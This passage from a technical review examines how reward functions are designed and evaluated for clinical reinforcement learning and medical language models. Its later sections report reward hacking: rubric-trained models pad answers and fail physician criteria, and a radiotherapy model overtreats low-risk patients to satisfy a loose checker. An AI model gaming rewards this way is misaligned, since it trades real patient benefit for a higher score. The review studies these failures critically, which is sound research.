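Learning the reward only from the best doctors requires a way to identify them. The ventilation researchers counted a case as expert if the patient needed a breathing tube only once and passed the tests of breathing without help. These outcomes depend on the patient's illness as well as the doctor's skill. The inferred reward matched 44.5% of sedation choices in the expert cases, but 63.4% in cases of supposedly worse care, where patients needed a tube more than once.

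Inverse reinforcement learning therefore seems more useful for studying practice than for setting a reward. An odd weight can be a reason to ask the doctors why they do what they do, and their answers may reveal a missing variable or a local rule.

### Comparing courses of care

Judging results doesn't require doctors to have chosen well. In *preference learning*, people say which of two courses of care was better, and a program looks for a reward that agrees with them. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

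chance that A is preferred to B = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards for the two courses. Suppose course A has step rewards of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, which total 1.2, and course B has 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, which total 0.2. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If judges prefer A nine times out of ten, training will widen the difference between the totals towards about 2.2.

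The formula can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. If all the judges think two courses are equally good, about half will pick each. If half strongly prefer a longer life and half strongly prefer a more comfortable one, the split is the same, so the model gives the two courses equal rewards in both cases.

How researchers present the choice also matters. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare two sets of outcomes without seeing which treatments produced them, so they can't favour a treatment they like. They see only a short summary of the patient, with facts that should affect how they weigh the outcomes. The method then models an average clinician, so it doesn't resolve disagreement between clinicians.

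### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Asking doctors to compare thousands of patients is expensive. Tan and colleagues used hospital discharge summaries instead, in the April 2026 sepsis study mentioned earlier. They gave the summaries to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and had it score each patient's course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death that better care might have prevented |
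| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems, or a move to end-of-life care |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The final data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays in Boston. The researchers paired patients with different scores and trained a reward function so that the higher-scoring patient would usually have the higher total reward. The language model also rated each summary from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. The researchers weighted each pair in training by the gap in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16, while a pair with scores of 4 and 3 and relevance ratings of 0.5 each gets 0.25. Language models can also write reward functions themselves,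 which the next section covers.

Three clinicians, who were also co-authors, scored 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with them averaged 0.910, compared with 0.917 between the clinicians. High agreement is easier to reach than it may seem, because the measure penalises large disagreements most and a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. The model's scores matched the clinicians' exactly 72% of the time, and the clinicians' scores matched each other's 74% of the time. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.661 between the model and the clinicians and 0.684 between the clinicians.

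So the model reads summaries about as well as these doctors do, but the scale may not measure what patients want. It ranks a long, inevitable death above a sudden one, by as much as it ranks a good recovery above a partial one. This makes sense for grading the hospital, but many patients might prefer the quicker death. The scale also tends to give a 3 to patients who move to hospice care, even if they chose to.

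Tan and colleagues then checked how closely several rewards tracked patients' outcomes. Organ-support-free days are the days in the first week when a patient was alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The numbers are rank correlations, so 1 or −1 would be a perfect match.

| Reward | Organ-support-free days | Death | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
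| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| Summaries with shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The learned reward correlated more strongly with organ-support-free days than the survival-only reward did, but slightly less strongly with death. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to distinguish good recoveries from bad ones. The survival-only reward's correlation with death is puzzling, though, because a reward that depends only on who died should correlate almost perfectly with death, unless the calculation used different definitions of death or of the reward.

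The result for discharge destination is partly circular, because the language model's input included where each patient went after hospital and instructions for interpreting that information.

After training, the researchers also squeezed each step's reward with the tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1, which could undo some of the learning. This preserves the order of individual steps but not necessarily of whole courses. Suppose one course has step rewards of 3 and 0 and another has 1.2 and 1.2. The first has the higher total, 3 against 2.4, but after squeezing with a scale of 1 the totals are about 1.0 and 1.7, so the second ranks higher. The averages still rose with the summary scores, so this didn't ruin the reward, but the policy was no longer maximising exactly the totals learned from the comparisons.

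### Hindsight and circular evidence

Doctors write discharge summaries after they know what happened, so a sensible decision followed by bad luck gets a low score, and a poor decision that the patient survived may get a high one. Averaging over thousands of patients removes some of the effect of luck, but not the confounding described in the first section, since the sickest patients receive the most vasopressors and also have the worst summaries.

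The summaries also cover the whole hospital stay, while the treatment data cover at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. If a patient recovers from sepsis and has a stroke two weeks later, the stroke lowers the score for the earlier treatment. The relevance rating is meant to limit this effect, but the clinicians agreed on it less than on any other rating.

Tan and colleagues tested the policies by measuring how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations. They checked whether patients did worse when the gap was larger, after adjusting for age and initial severity of illness. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with 0.84 fewer organ-support-free days for the policy trained on summaries and 0.62 fewer for the survival-only policy. The associations with death were nearly the same for the two policies.

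This test favours policies that recommend little treatment. If a policy recommends few vasopressors, the doctors' doses will differ from it most in patients who received a lot of them. Those patients have fewer organ-support-free days by definition, because a day on vasopressors doesn't count as one. The policy trained on summaries did recommend minimal treatment for less severely ill patients and only selective use of vasopressors for the others.

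The study's control suggests the same problem. Patients whose treatment was further from a policy that picked doses at random came out of shock about 4.2 hours sooner. Random doses are middling on average, so patients who needed no treatment are the furthest from them. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but this one is more than half the size of their own policy's 7.8-hour association, which is in the opposite direction. They do say that their results are associations and don't show that following their policy would help.

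The researchers also tested the reward on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The Dutch records lacked several variables, so they retrained the reward on Boston data using only the variables that both hospitals had, then applied it unchanged to the Amsterdam patients. It again tracked organ-support-free days better than survival alone did (0.74 against 0.68) and death less well (−0.69 against −0.76). This is good evidence that the reward works on another hospital's records. It doesn't show whether the policies do, because the researchers retrained those in Amsterdam. The test of doses has the same weakness there.

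Even a flawless version of this reward would apply the same values to everyone. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* points out that each patient in a trial experiences only one course of treatment, so no patient can say from experience which of two courses they prefer. Comparisons between patients produce a reward for the population, which can't reflect that one person cares more about pain and another about walking.

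### Letting patients draw the reward

People with type 1 diabetes make treatment decisions every day and often know things that a glucose sensor can't detect. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) propose letting them draw the reward. Under a chart of past glucose levels and insulin doses, the patient draws a line whose height ranges from −1 where things went badly to +1 where they went well. A program learns to predict this line and uses its predictions to label the rest of the patient's records.

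Emerson and colleagues argue that this suits insulin better than comparing pairs. Insulin acts over hours, so a preference for one day over another gives little information about which dose was responsible.

The system first trains a cautious policy using the Magni risk curve, and then adjusts it to the patient's drawing by maximising

λ × (value of the dose under the patient's reward) − (dose − cautious dose)²

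The patient sets λ with a slider. If the value rises by k for each extra unit of insulin, the best dose is the cautious dose plus λk/2, so doubling λ doubles the departure from the cautious dose. Emerson and colleagues call the term that discourages this departure a safety constraint, but it is a penalty that a high enough λ could outweigh. A real device would also need a fixed limit on the dose.

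The tests used three virtual patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child), with labels generated by formulas rather than drawn by real patients. The system met all three of its goals (more time in range, less time below range and steadier glucose), and its risk score was lower than a standard controller's on two of them.

In another test, the labels favoured more insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the controller gave the extra insulin after the meal, so a patient who had asked for it beforehand would not get the treatment they wanted. Emerson and colleagues suspect that the training records contained too little variation in doses before meals.

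Performance also held up when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. They present this as robustness to mistakes, which is reassuring for safety, but it also suggests that the labels had limited influence. The goals in that test were close to what the original controller already did, so the system might adapt little to a patient with unusual goals.

### Estimating what each patient cares about

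Questionnaires are another way to find a patient's weights. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, treat a patient's preference as a hidden number H and estimate it from answers about what matters in the patient's life. The reward at each stage of treatment is

Φ(H) × (effectiveness score) + (1 − Φ(H)) × (side-effect score)

Higher scores are better on both scales. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, turns H into a weight between 0 and 1. An H of 0 gives equal weights, and an H of 1 gives effectiveness a weight of 0.84.

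Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy. While living in a city, the student accepts a higher risk of seizures to keep a clear head for studying, and gives up driving as a result. After moving to the suburbs, the student needs to drive and makes the opposite choice. Suppose drug A scores 0.9 for seizure control and 0.4 for mental clarity, and drug B scores 0.6 and 0.8. In the city, with H at −0.5, the weight on seizure control is 0.31 and drug B has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.56. In the suburbs, with H at 1, drug A has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.63.

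Because the formula is a weighted sum, only the average estimate of the weight affects the choice. If this student's weight is equally likely to be 0.31 or 0.84 after the questionnaire, the average is 0.575, and drug A scores 0.688 against 0.685 for drug B. The program would recommend drug A even though there is a 50% chance that drug B suits the student much better. It would make more sense to ask another question.

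*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* extends the idea to any number of outcomes and can use other evidence of preferences, such as satisfaction ratings and choices between hypothetical treatments. It also limits how much a patient can lose when the estimate is uncertain. But it assumes that each patient has one fixed set of weights. Zhong and Wang let the weights change between stages, so their method better handles the earlier objection that living with a side effect can change how much someone minds it.

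Both methods estimate preferences and treatment effects separately. This works only if preferences don't affect the outcome in ways that the records don't show. For example, patients who hate feeling drowsy may skip doses without saying so, which makes the drug work less well for them. Unless the questionnaire or medical history shows this, the program will overestimate the drug's effect on these patients.

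The evidence for both methods comes from simulations. The simulations for latent utility Q-learning imitate a trial of chronic back pain treatments at twelve American sites. Back pain is a good test case because some patients mainly want less pain and others mainly want to move more easily. Neither study shows that real patients would be happier with the treatments chosen.

### When patients and clinicians disagree

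Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite a survey about cholesterol drugs in which patients and providers ranked six features. After the risk of liver damage, patients cared most about how they would take the drug and how often. Providers ranked those two features last.

Their own study simulates such disagreements with 10,000 invented cases about whether patients take their medication. A language model produces two numerical descriptions of each case, one from the community's point of view and one from a physician's. The program scores both and combines them:

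combined score = α × (community score) + (1 − α) × (physician score)

Here α is a mixing weight that the program learns from feedback. The simulated community labels cover every case but contain some random errors. The physician labels cover only some cases and are biased towards marking patients as taking their medication.

The program learned to shift weight away from the less reliable source, but it shifted too much. When only one source had errors, α moved close to 0 or 1, although values between about 0.4 and 0.6 gave the most accurate predictions. When neither source had errors, α still drifted towards 1. The program was rewarded for agreeing with the labels, which turned out to be a different goal from predicting what patients did.

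The simulation also can't show whose values should prevail. When two labels disagree about whether someone takes a pill, one of them is wrong, but no fact determines how much a monthly injection is worth compared with a daily tablet. A program that treated patients' values as noisy labels could give them less weight simply because patients disagree with one another more than doctors do.

Averaging clinicians' and patients' weights can look fair even when the result follows only one side's preference. Suppose a tablet scores 0.7 for effectiveness and 0.3 for convenience, and an injection scores 0.6 and 0.9. The injection is better if the weight on convenience is above 0.14. A patient with a weight of 0.4 would choose the injection, and a doctor with a weight of 0.05 would choose the tablet. Their average is 0.225, so the patient's choice is selected. If the injection were slightly less effective,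 the same average would select the doctor's choice.

The main argument for letting patients set the reward is that they live with the results. A doctor has no special knowledge of how much a particular person minds nausea or injections. The argument for clinicians is that patients can misjudge risks they have never experienced, and that their answers may change with mood, pain or the wording of a question. Someone with severe depression may for a few weeks put little weight on survival, then put a great deal on it after treatment.

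These arguments are largely about different things, which suggests dividing the work. Clinicians should estimate what each treatment will do and rule out the dangerous ones, and patients should set the weights on outcomes that mainly affect them. In the example above, the doctor might know that people often forget to take the tablet. That should lower the tablet's effectiveness score, but it is no reason to override the patient's weight on convenience. Neither the clinician nor the patient alone should decide how to weigh harms to other people, such as antibiotic resistance.

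Liew, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation*, propose something similar for patients recovering from conditions such as stroke. The clinician and patient agree on the goals and their weights, and set firm limits, such as a maximum amount of practice. The program then recommends a plan and forecasts its results, and the clinician and patient can change the weights and run it again. Seeing the forecast could help patients notice that their weights don't reflect what they want. It also gives the clinician a chance to steer patients, and a tired patient may accept the default.

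This arrangement requires a patient who can take part. Most people on a ventilator are sedated or too ill to answer questions, so their preferences have to come from earlier statements or from relatives, who often guess wrong. If nobody knows what the patient would want, the program has to use a reward based on other people's preferences. The clinician should be able to see when this has happened, because the recommendation will otherwise look the same as one based on the patient's own answers.

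## How are treatment guidelines built into the reward?

Guidelines are an obvious source for a reward because committees of specialists have already agreed on them. A designer can penalise the program for missing a guideline's target or forbid treatments that the guideline rules out. A language model can also turn medical knowledge into reward code, or propose treatment plans that a designer scores against the guidelines.

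### Penalties for missing a target

Sepsis guidelines recommend a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 mmHg. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on survival alone and another on survival plus this target. They used 20,496 intensive-care stays from Boston, divided into four-hour steps. Both policies earned +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The second also received this penalty at every step with low pressure:

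penalty = pressure − 65

A reading of 55 therefore subtracts 10. The records cover 72 hours, or 18 steps, so the total penalty can exceed the reward for survival. Without discounting, a patient who stays at 53 throughout and survives scores −116, while one who dies with normal pressure scores −100. Few patients stay that low for three days, but one point per mmHg is a strong assumption, and Drudi and colleagues don't explain it.

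The 95% lower bound on estimated value was 88.64 for the policy with the target and 86.01 for the survival-only policy. Both bounds come from weighted importance sampling, which the next section explains. Each policy was scored on its own reward, which puts the policy with the target at a disadvantage because the penalty can only lower its score. The gap of 2.6 points is equivalent to about 1.3 percentage points of survival.

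The result is still odd, because the survival-only program found the best possible policy for survival in a model of the training records. The other policy's lead must come from differences between that model and the records used for evaluation. The pressure penalty may have steered the program away from treatments that looked good by chance, or the lead may itself be due to chance. Drudi and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference.

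The two policies treated patients with low pressure very differently:

| Treatment chosen | Survival only | Survival plus target |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08 to 0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor, 0.20 to 0.45 µg/kg/min | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor, above 0.45 µg/kg/min | 8.6% | 13.7% |

With the target, the program chose the two highest dose bands 37% of the time, compared with 21% without it. But it chose doses above 0.08 less often (50% compared with 60%), so it concentrated large doses in fewer cases.

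Drudi and colleagues suggest that aggressive doses may be desirable, because the policy that used them scored best. They add that patients with low blood pressure may stop responding to fluid later in their stay, after which more fluid causes swelling. This is plausible, but the policy could also be meeting the target by overdosing patients, the danger mentioned in the first section. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, which stops the penalty whether or not more blood reaches the kidneys. High doses can also disturb the heart's rhythm or cut off blood to the fingers and gut, and the reward doesn't penalize either harm.

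The penalty is also cruder than the guideline. The 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, which the researchers cite, recommends an initial target of 65 over higher ones. A large British trial published in 2020 aimed for 60 to 65 in older patients with low pressure. These patients received less vasopressor and died no more often than those given usual care. This reward would subtract 54 points for keeping a patient at 62 for three days, more than a quarter of the difference in reward between survival and death.

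The study can't tell better care from target-chasing. Scoring both policies on survival alone would be an easy first check.

### Forbidden treatments and matching bonuses

Guidelines can also supply constraints of the kind described earlier. *Action masking* applies them when the program chooses a treatment. The program estimates the value of every treatment, removes the forbidden ones and picks the best of the rest. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, the program removes penicillin however highly it scores.

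In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (2025), Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues used records of 3,175 members of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They trained a program to choose which of nine kinds of support a care team should offer next, such as help with housing, food or a chronic condition. A mask removed options that broke clinical rules or didn't suit the patient's current state. The reward penalised emergency visits and hospital admissions, gave credit for lowering a risk score, and included a "matching bonus" for choosing support that fitted the patient's main area of risk.

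The program receives the matching bonus for making the expected choice, whether or not that choice works. If the bonus is 1 point and an admission subtracts 10, the program will choose the matching option even when another option would lower the chance of admission by nine percentage points more.

In a simulation, the program cut the share of patients with an acute event from 58% to 46%. It did so by recommending a very different mix of support:

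| Type of support | Care teams | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health | 34% | 4% |
| Housing | 10% | 3% |
| Food | 9% | 1% |

About 38% of these patients had depression, 27% had unstable housing and 23% lacked reliable access to food. Basu and colleagues reviewed 200 cases where the program and the care teams disagreed, and report that the program often identified substance use behind anxiety or depression. That may be right, but care teams had offered substance use support less than 0.1% of the time, so the records contain almost no evidence of its effect. The simulated benefit therefore depends partly on a guess about that effect.

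Basu and colleagues chose a learning algorithm that they expected to stay close to existing practice, but the table suggests that it didn't. The mask didn't prevent this either, because a clinically acceptable option can still have almost no data behind it. The sepsis researchers addressed this problem by excluding any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records.

Mistakes in a mask are also hard to find. Strong evidence can outweigh a badly chosen penalty, but a program never selects a masked treatment, so its results can't show that the mask was wrong. Masks therefore suit rules with very few exceptions, such as allergies, better than targets like 65 mmHg.

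### Medical knowledge written as code

Turning medical knowledge into formulas takes work for every new disease. *medR*, the automated method mentioned in the first section, gives most of this work to a language model. The model receives statistics on each measurement, including how often it is missing and how it correlates with death and treatment. It picks the most useful measurements by voting over repeated runs, and clinicians check the choice. It then writes a reward function as computer code in this form:

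reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (treatment intensity)

Φ = time decay × sum of (weight × stability × freshness) over the measurements

Stability is highest when a measurement is at a healthy value. Freshness falls as the measurement gets older, so in the printed sepsis example a 12-hour-old reading counts 14% as much as a new one. The last term in the reward penalizes treatment, so the lighter of two treatments with the same effect scores higher.

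The first two terms look like potential-based shaping, which is normally added to a main reward and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but here there is no main reward. The formula doesn't include death either, so Φ is its only measure of health.

The language model writes 20 candidate functions, and the researchers run three tests on each using past records. A good candidate gives higher totals to patients who survived with stable organ function, lower totals where the data were stale, and higher totals where patients improved on small doses. The researchers discard any candidate that another beats on all three tests, then pick the one closest to a perfect score on all three. The first test is flawed as printed because it counts organ function as stable only if the SOFA score stays within 2 points of its starting value in either direction. A patient who recovers from 12 to 6 therefore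 gets no more credit for stability than one who worsens from 12 to 18.

The printed examples also contain medical mistakes. The ventilator reward always gives a higher score for lower carbon dioxide in the blood, although a comment in the same code lists the normal range as 35 to 45 mmHg. A normal reading of 40 gets a stability score of 0.52, while a dangerously low 20 gets 0.92. A ventilator can lower carbon dioxide by giving bigger or faster breaths, and big breaths can injure the lungs. A clinician who read the finished code would probably notice this, so checking only the choice of measurements isn't enough.

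In the sepsis example, the charge for treatment is far too large. The lowest dose of one drug costs 0.0625 an hour. Because of the time decay and discounting, the difference between the best and worst possible condition after 72 hours is worth only about 0.17. Three early hours on the lowest dose cost more than that, so a program that truly maximised this reward would hardly treat anyone whose record ran for the full 72 hours. The training algorithm limits the damage by favouring actions that clinicians often took. (The printed code also uses a variable that it never defines, so it wouldn't run without repair.)

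The researchers tested medR on sepsis, ventilator settings and dialysis dosing, with 7,501, 2,168 and 857 patients. Higher values are better:

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on step-by-step measures | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on a mixture of both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
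| Trained on medR's reward (written by GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Every policy's value in the table comes from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the values measure how closely each policy fits that model's criteria for good care, not deaths or recoveries.

Even on this measure, medR clearly beats the hand-made rewards only on ventilation. In sepsis, its confidence interval overlaps the step-by-step reward's. On dialysis, it leads the survival-only reward by 0.2 points, but the confidence intervals are about 35 points wide. *medR* reports a dialysis score 60.3% higher than the clinicians', but the survival-only reward's score is about 60.1% higher by the same calculation.

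When GPT-5 wrote a sepsis reward without medR's formula, the resulting policy scored −28.7. When a much smaller model followed the formula, the policy scored better, at −12.4. If the scoring can be trusted, the formula mattered more than the size of the language model.

### Checking a language model's plan

Language models can also propose treatment plans in words. A checker then has to decide whether each plan follows the guideline.

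*RadOncReason*, a 2025 student project by Haile Teshome at Stanford, bases its reward for radiotherapy plans on American guidelines, which sort prostate cancer patients into risk groups and list suitable treatments for each. A checker gives each part of a plan 1 point if it suits the patient's risk group, 0.3 if it would suit a different group and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0.9 times the weighted average of these scores, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. A correctly formatted plan designed entirely for high-risk patients gets only 0.37 if the patient is low-risk.

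A looser checker accepted any dose within a broad range and did not account for patient risk. Teshome combined it with a bonus for using guideline keywords in the reasoning. The model learned to give low- and intermediate-risk patients the high-risk treatment: a high radiation dose, long-term hormone therapy and radiation to the pelvic lymph nodes. Adding risk to the checker removed this overtreatment, and Teshome concludes that safety depended on including patient risk in the reward.

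That lesson seems right, but the project tested only 50 prostate cases, and the reference plans came from the guideline rather than from doctors. Agreement rose from 0.970 to 1.000 with the stricter checker, but the model had learned to reproduce a table that ordinary software could look up.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. They turned 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small programs, each of which takes facts such as age and kidney function and returns a recommendation. They ran these programs on invented patients to produce practice questions with known answers. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

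The share of correct recommendations rose from 58.7% to 68.3% on 300 test cases from guidelines kept out of training. Accuracy rose from 49% to 61% on the 100 of these cases in which the researchers had changed one fact so that the recommendation should change too. Another language model supplied the answer key, so these figures don't measure how often doctors would agree with the recommendations.

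Shen and colleagues also tried an extra reward for reasoning consistent with the guideline, but it lowered average accuracy on four other medical tests from 58.9% to 56.2%. Bhatt and Zitnik found a similar conflict on a cancer benchmark in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026). Training a model to copy the guideline's decision path as well as its answer raised its adherence score from 53.1 to 71.3 but lowered its accuracy score from 78.0 to 64.0.

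Part of the trouble is that several paths can lead to the same decision. British and Brazilian guidelines, for example, reach the same advice about a blood test for heart damage by different steps. Bhatt and Zitnik therefore compare the model's path with several plausible ones, and count the path only if the answer is correct:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.2 × path score)

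This raised accuracy to 82.5 and adherence to 73.5. The path score is crude, though, because it counts shared words, and phrases that mean the same thing, such as "start anticoagulation" and "begin a blood thinner", can have no words in common.

Guidelines often allow more than one treatment as well as more than one path. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a liver cancer model that is rewarded for ranking treatments from a guideline-approved set, so it doesn't have to pick a single correct one.

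### Checklists written by doctors

Many medical questions have no guideline that a program can apply, so researchers use rubrics, or checklists for grading answers. The best-known collection is HealthBench. According to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), it has 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations. A judge model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results.

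Researchers have trained models directly on HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, used 4,000 of its conversations for training and the rest for testing. Writing a rubric for every case is expensive, but *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that reusable general criteria worked about as well as human-written criteria for each case. Paying doctors to edit rubrics still seems worthwhile, since physician-edited rubrics in *ClinAlign* (2026) gave better results than the machine-written drafts.

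A weighted sum has the same weakness here as in the cancer rewards described earlier. An answer that loses points for not telling a patient to call an ambulance can make them up with enough general advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Consistent with these results, training raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

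The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. With this change, the rubric score reached 35.0 and the physician-criteria score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score on the physician criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking more to what rubrics contain than to how their scores are calculated (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). In the rubrics they studied, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and under 9% went to errors or things to avoid. Language-model judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, judges from the same three language models preferred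 the untrained model on 78.4% of questions, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Both explanations probably hold. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physician criteria, so the arithmetic explains only part of the loss. The judges in both studies were language models, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

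### Old guidelines, conflicting guidelines and unusual patients

Guidelines change, and a model trained on an old one will keep following it. Shen and colleagues kept only the newest version of each guideline they collected, but that version may still be out of date. Their main example uses a 2010 guideline on exercise in type 2 diabetes, which the American Diabetes Association updated in 2016. They also tried to keep only American sources because recommendations differ between countries, so a hospital outside the United States would need a different set of guidelines.

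Where the guideline sits in the system affects how easy it is to update. A hospital can edit a mask in an afternoon, but a change to the reward has no effect until someone retrains the program. Bhatt and Zitnik designed their model to work without looking up guidelines, which is convenient but means that new recommendations won't reach it automatically. They warn that such a model can give fluent but outdated advice, and that some guidelines contain contested rules based on demographic factors.

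Guidelines are harder to build into the reward for patients with several diseases, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. The 2021 sepsis guideline suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours for patients in shock, which is 2.4 litres for someone weighing 80 kg. If that patient also has severe heart failure, a heart specialist may want to give much less. If both rules were masks, they could leave no permitted treatment. If they were penalties, the program would choose whichever treatment broke the rule with the smaller weight, even if nobody had set the weights with this conflict in mind. The MedGuideX questions don't teach a model to handle such cases, because each question comes from a single recommendation.

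Guidelines also describe typical patients. A recommendation can be right for most people with a disease but wrong for someone who is pregnant, unusually frail or already taking an interacting drug. If the reward measures only agreement with the guideline, a program loses points for treating these patients differently, so the reward can't train it to improve on the guideline.

A designer could instead make the guideline the default and add a penalty for departing from it. If the penalty is 2 points, the program will depart only when the estimated gain elsewhere is more than 2 points. This allows the program to improve on the guideline, but it also allows departures based on bad estimates, especially for patients with few similar cases in the records.

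A program that can depart from guidelines should therefore give a reason that a clinician can check, including which fact about the patient makes the usual treatment unsuitable. A written explanation isn't enough. In the Stanford student project, shuffling the steps of the best models' reasoning changed at most 4% of their plans, so the reasoning had little influence on what they recommended. The edited cases in *MedGuideX* suggest a better test, which is to change the cited fact and run the program again. If the stated reason for withholding fluid is heart failure, and the program still withholds fluid after heart failure is deleted from the record, the clinician shouldn't rely on that reason.

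## Can a reward function be checked before patients are treated under it?

Changing one fact in a record tests a single recommendation. Before using a program to advise on thousands of patients, a hospital also needs to know how they would fare under the whole policy and whether the reward measures what it should.

Most researchers try to answer both questions from old records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning. Three tested their program prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past data.

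### Estimating results from old records

Weighted importance sampling, a common method of off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would have:

weight = product, over all decisions, of (chance that the new policy picks the recorded treatment) / (chance that clinicians pick it)

estimated value = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights

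Take three patients with two decisions each, and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Patient | First decision | Second decision | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 6 | +100 |
| B | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 1.5 | −100 |
| C | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 0.5 | +100 |

The doctors' average return is 33.3, and the estimate for the new policy is (600 − 150 + 50) / 8, or 62.5. The new policy looks much better largely because of patient A, who has three quarters of the weight. If A had died, the estimate would have been −87.5.

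The records don't contain the chances on the bottom of each fraction. Researchers estimate them from what doctors did for similar patients, but there is no accepted standard for how good the estimate has to be (Sun and Tang, 2025, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If A's doctor chose a treatment because A already looked better, and nobody wrote that down, the calculation attributes A's survival to the treatment.

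### Too few matching patients

Matching patients become rarer with every decision. If a new policy agrees with the doctors 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 18 patients in 1,000 would match throughout 72 hours of four-hour steps. With hourly steps, about one in ten million would. Researchers usually make the policy slightly random before evaluating it, so that patients who don't match keep a small weight instead of dropping out.

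The *effective sample size* shows how many patients the estimate really depends on:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the three patients above, it is 64 / 38.5, or about 1.7.

Sun and Tang's study shows how small the effective sample size can get. They trained sepsis policies on 18,377 intensive-care stays and kept 15% of them, about 2,760, for the final test. Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate. The doctors scored 94.09. One learned policy scored 96.88, which would mean preventing nearly half of all deaths, but its effective sample size was 2.19, and Sun and Tang flag the result as unreliable. Its 95% confidence interval, from 91.58 to 99.89, looks far too narrow for an estimate that depends on about two patients. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same records,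 so it doesn't account for kinds of patient missing from those records.

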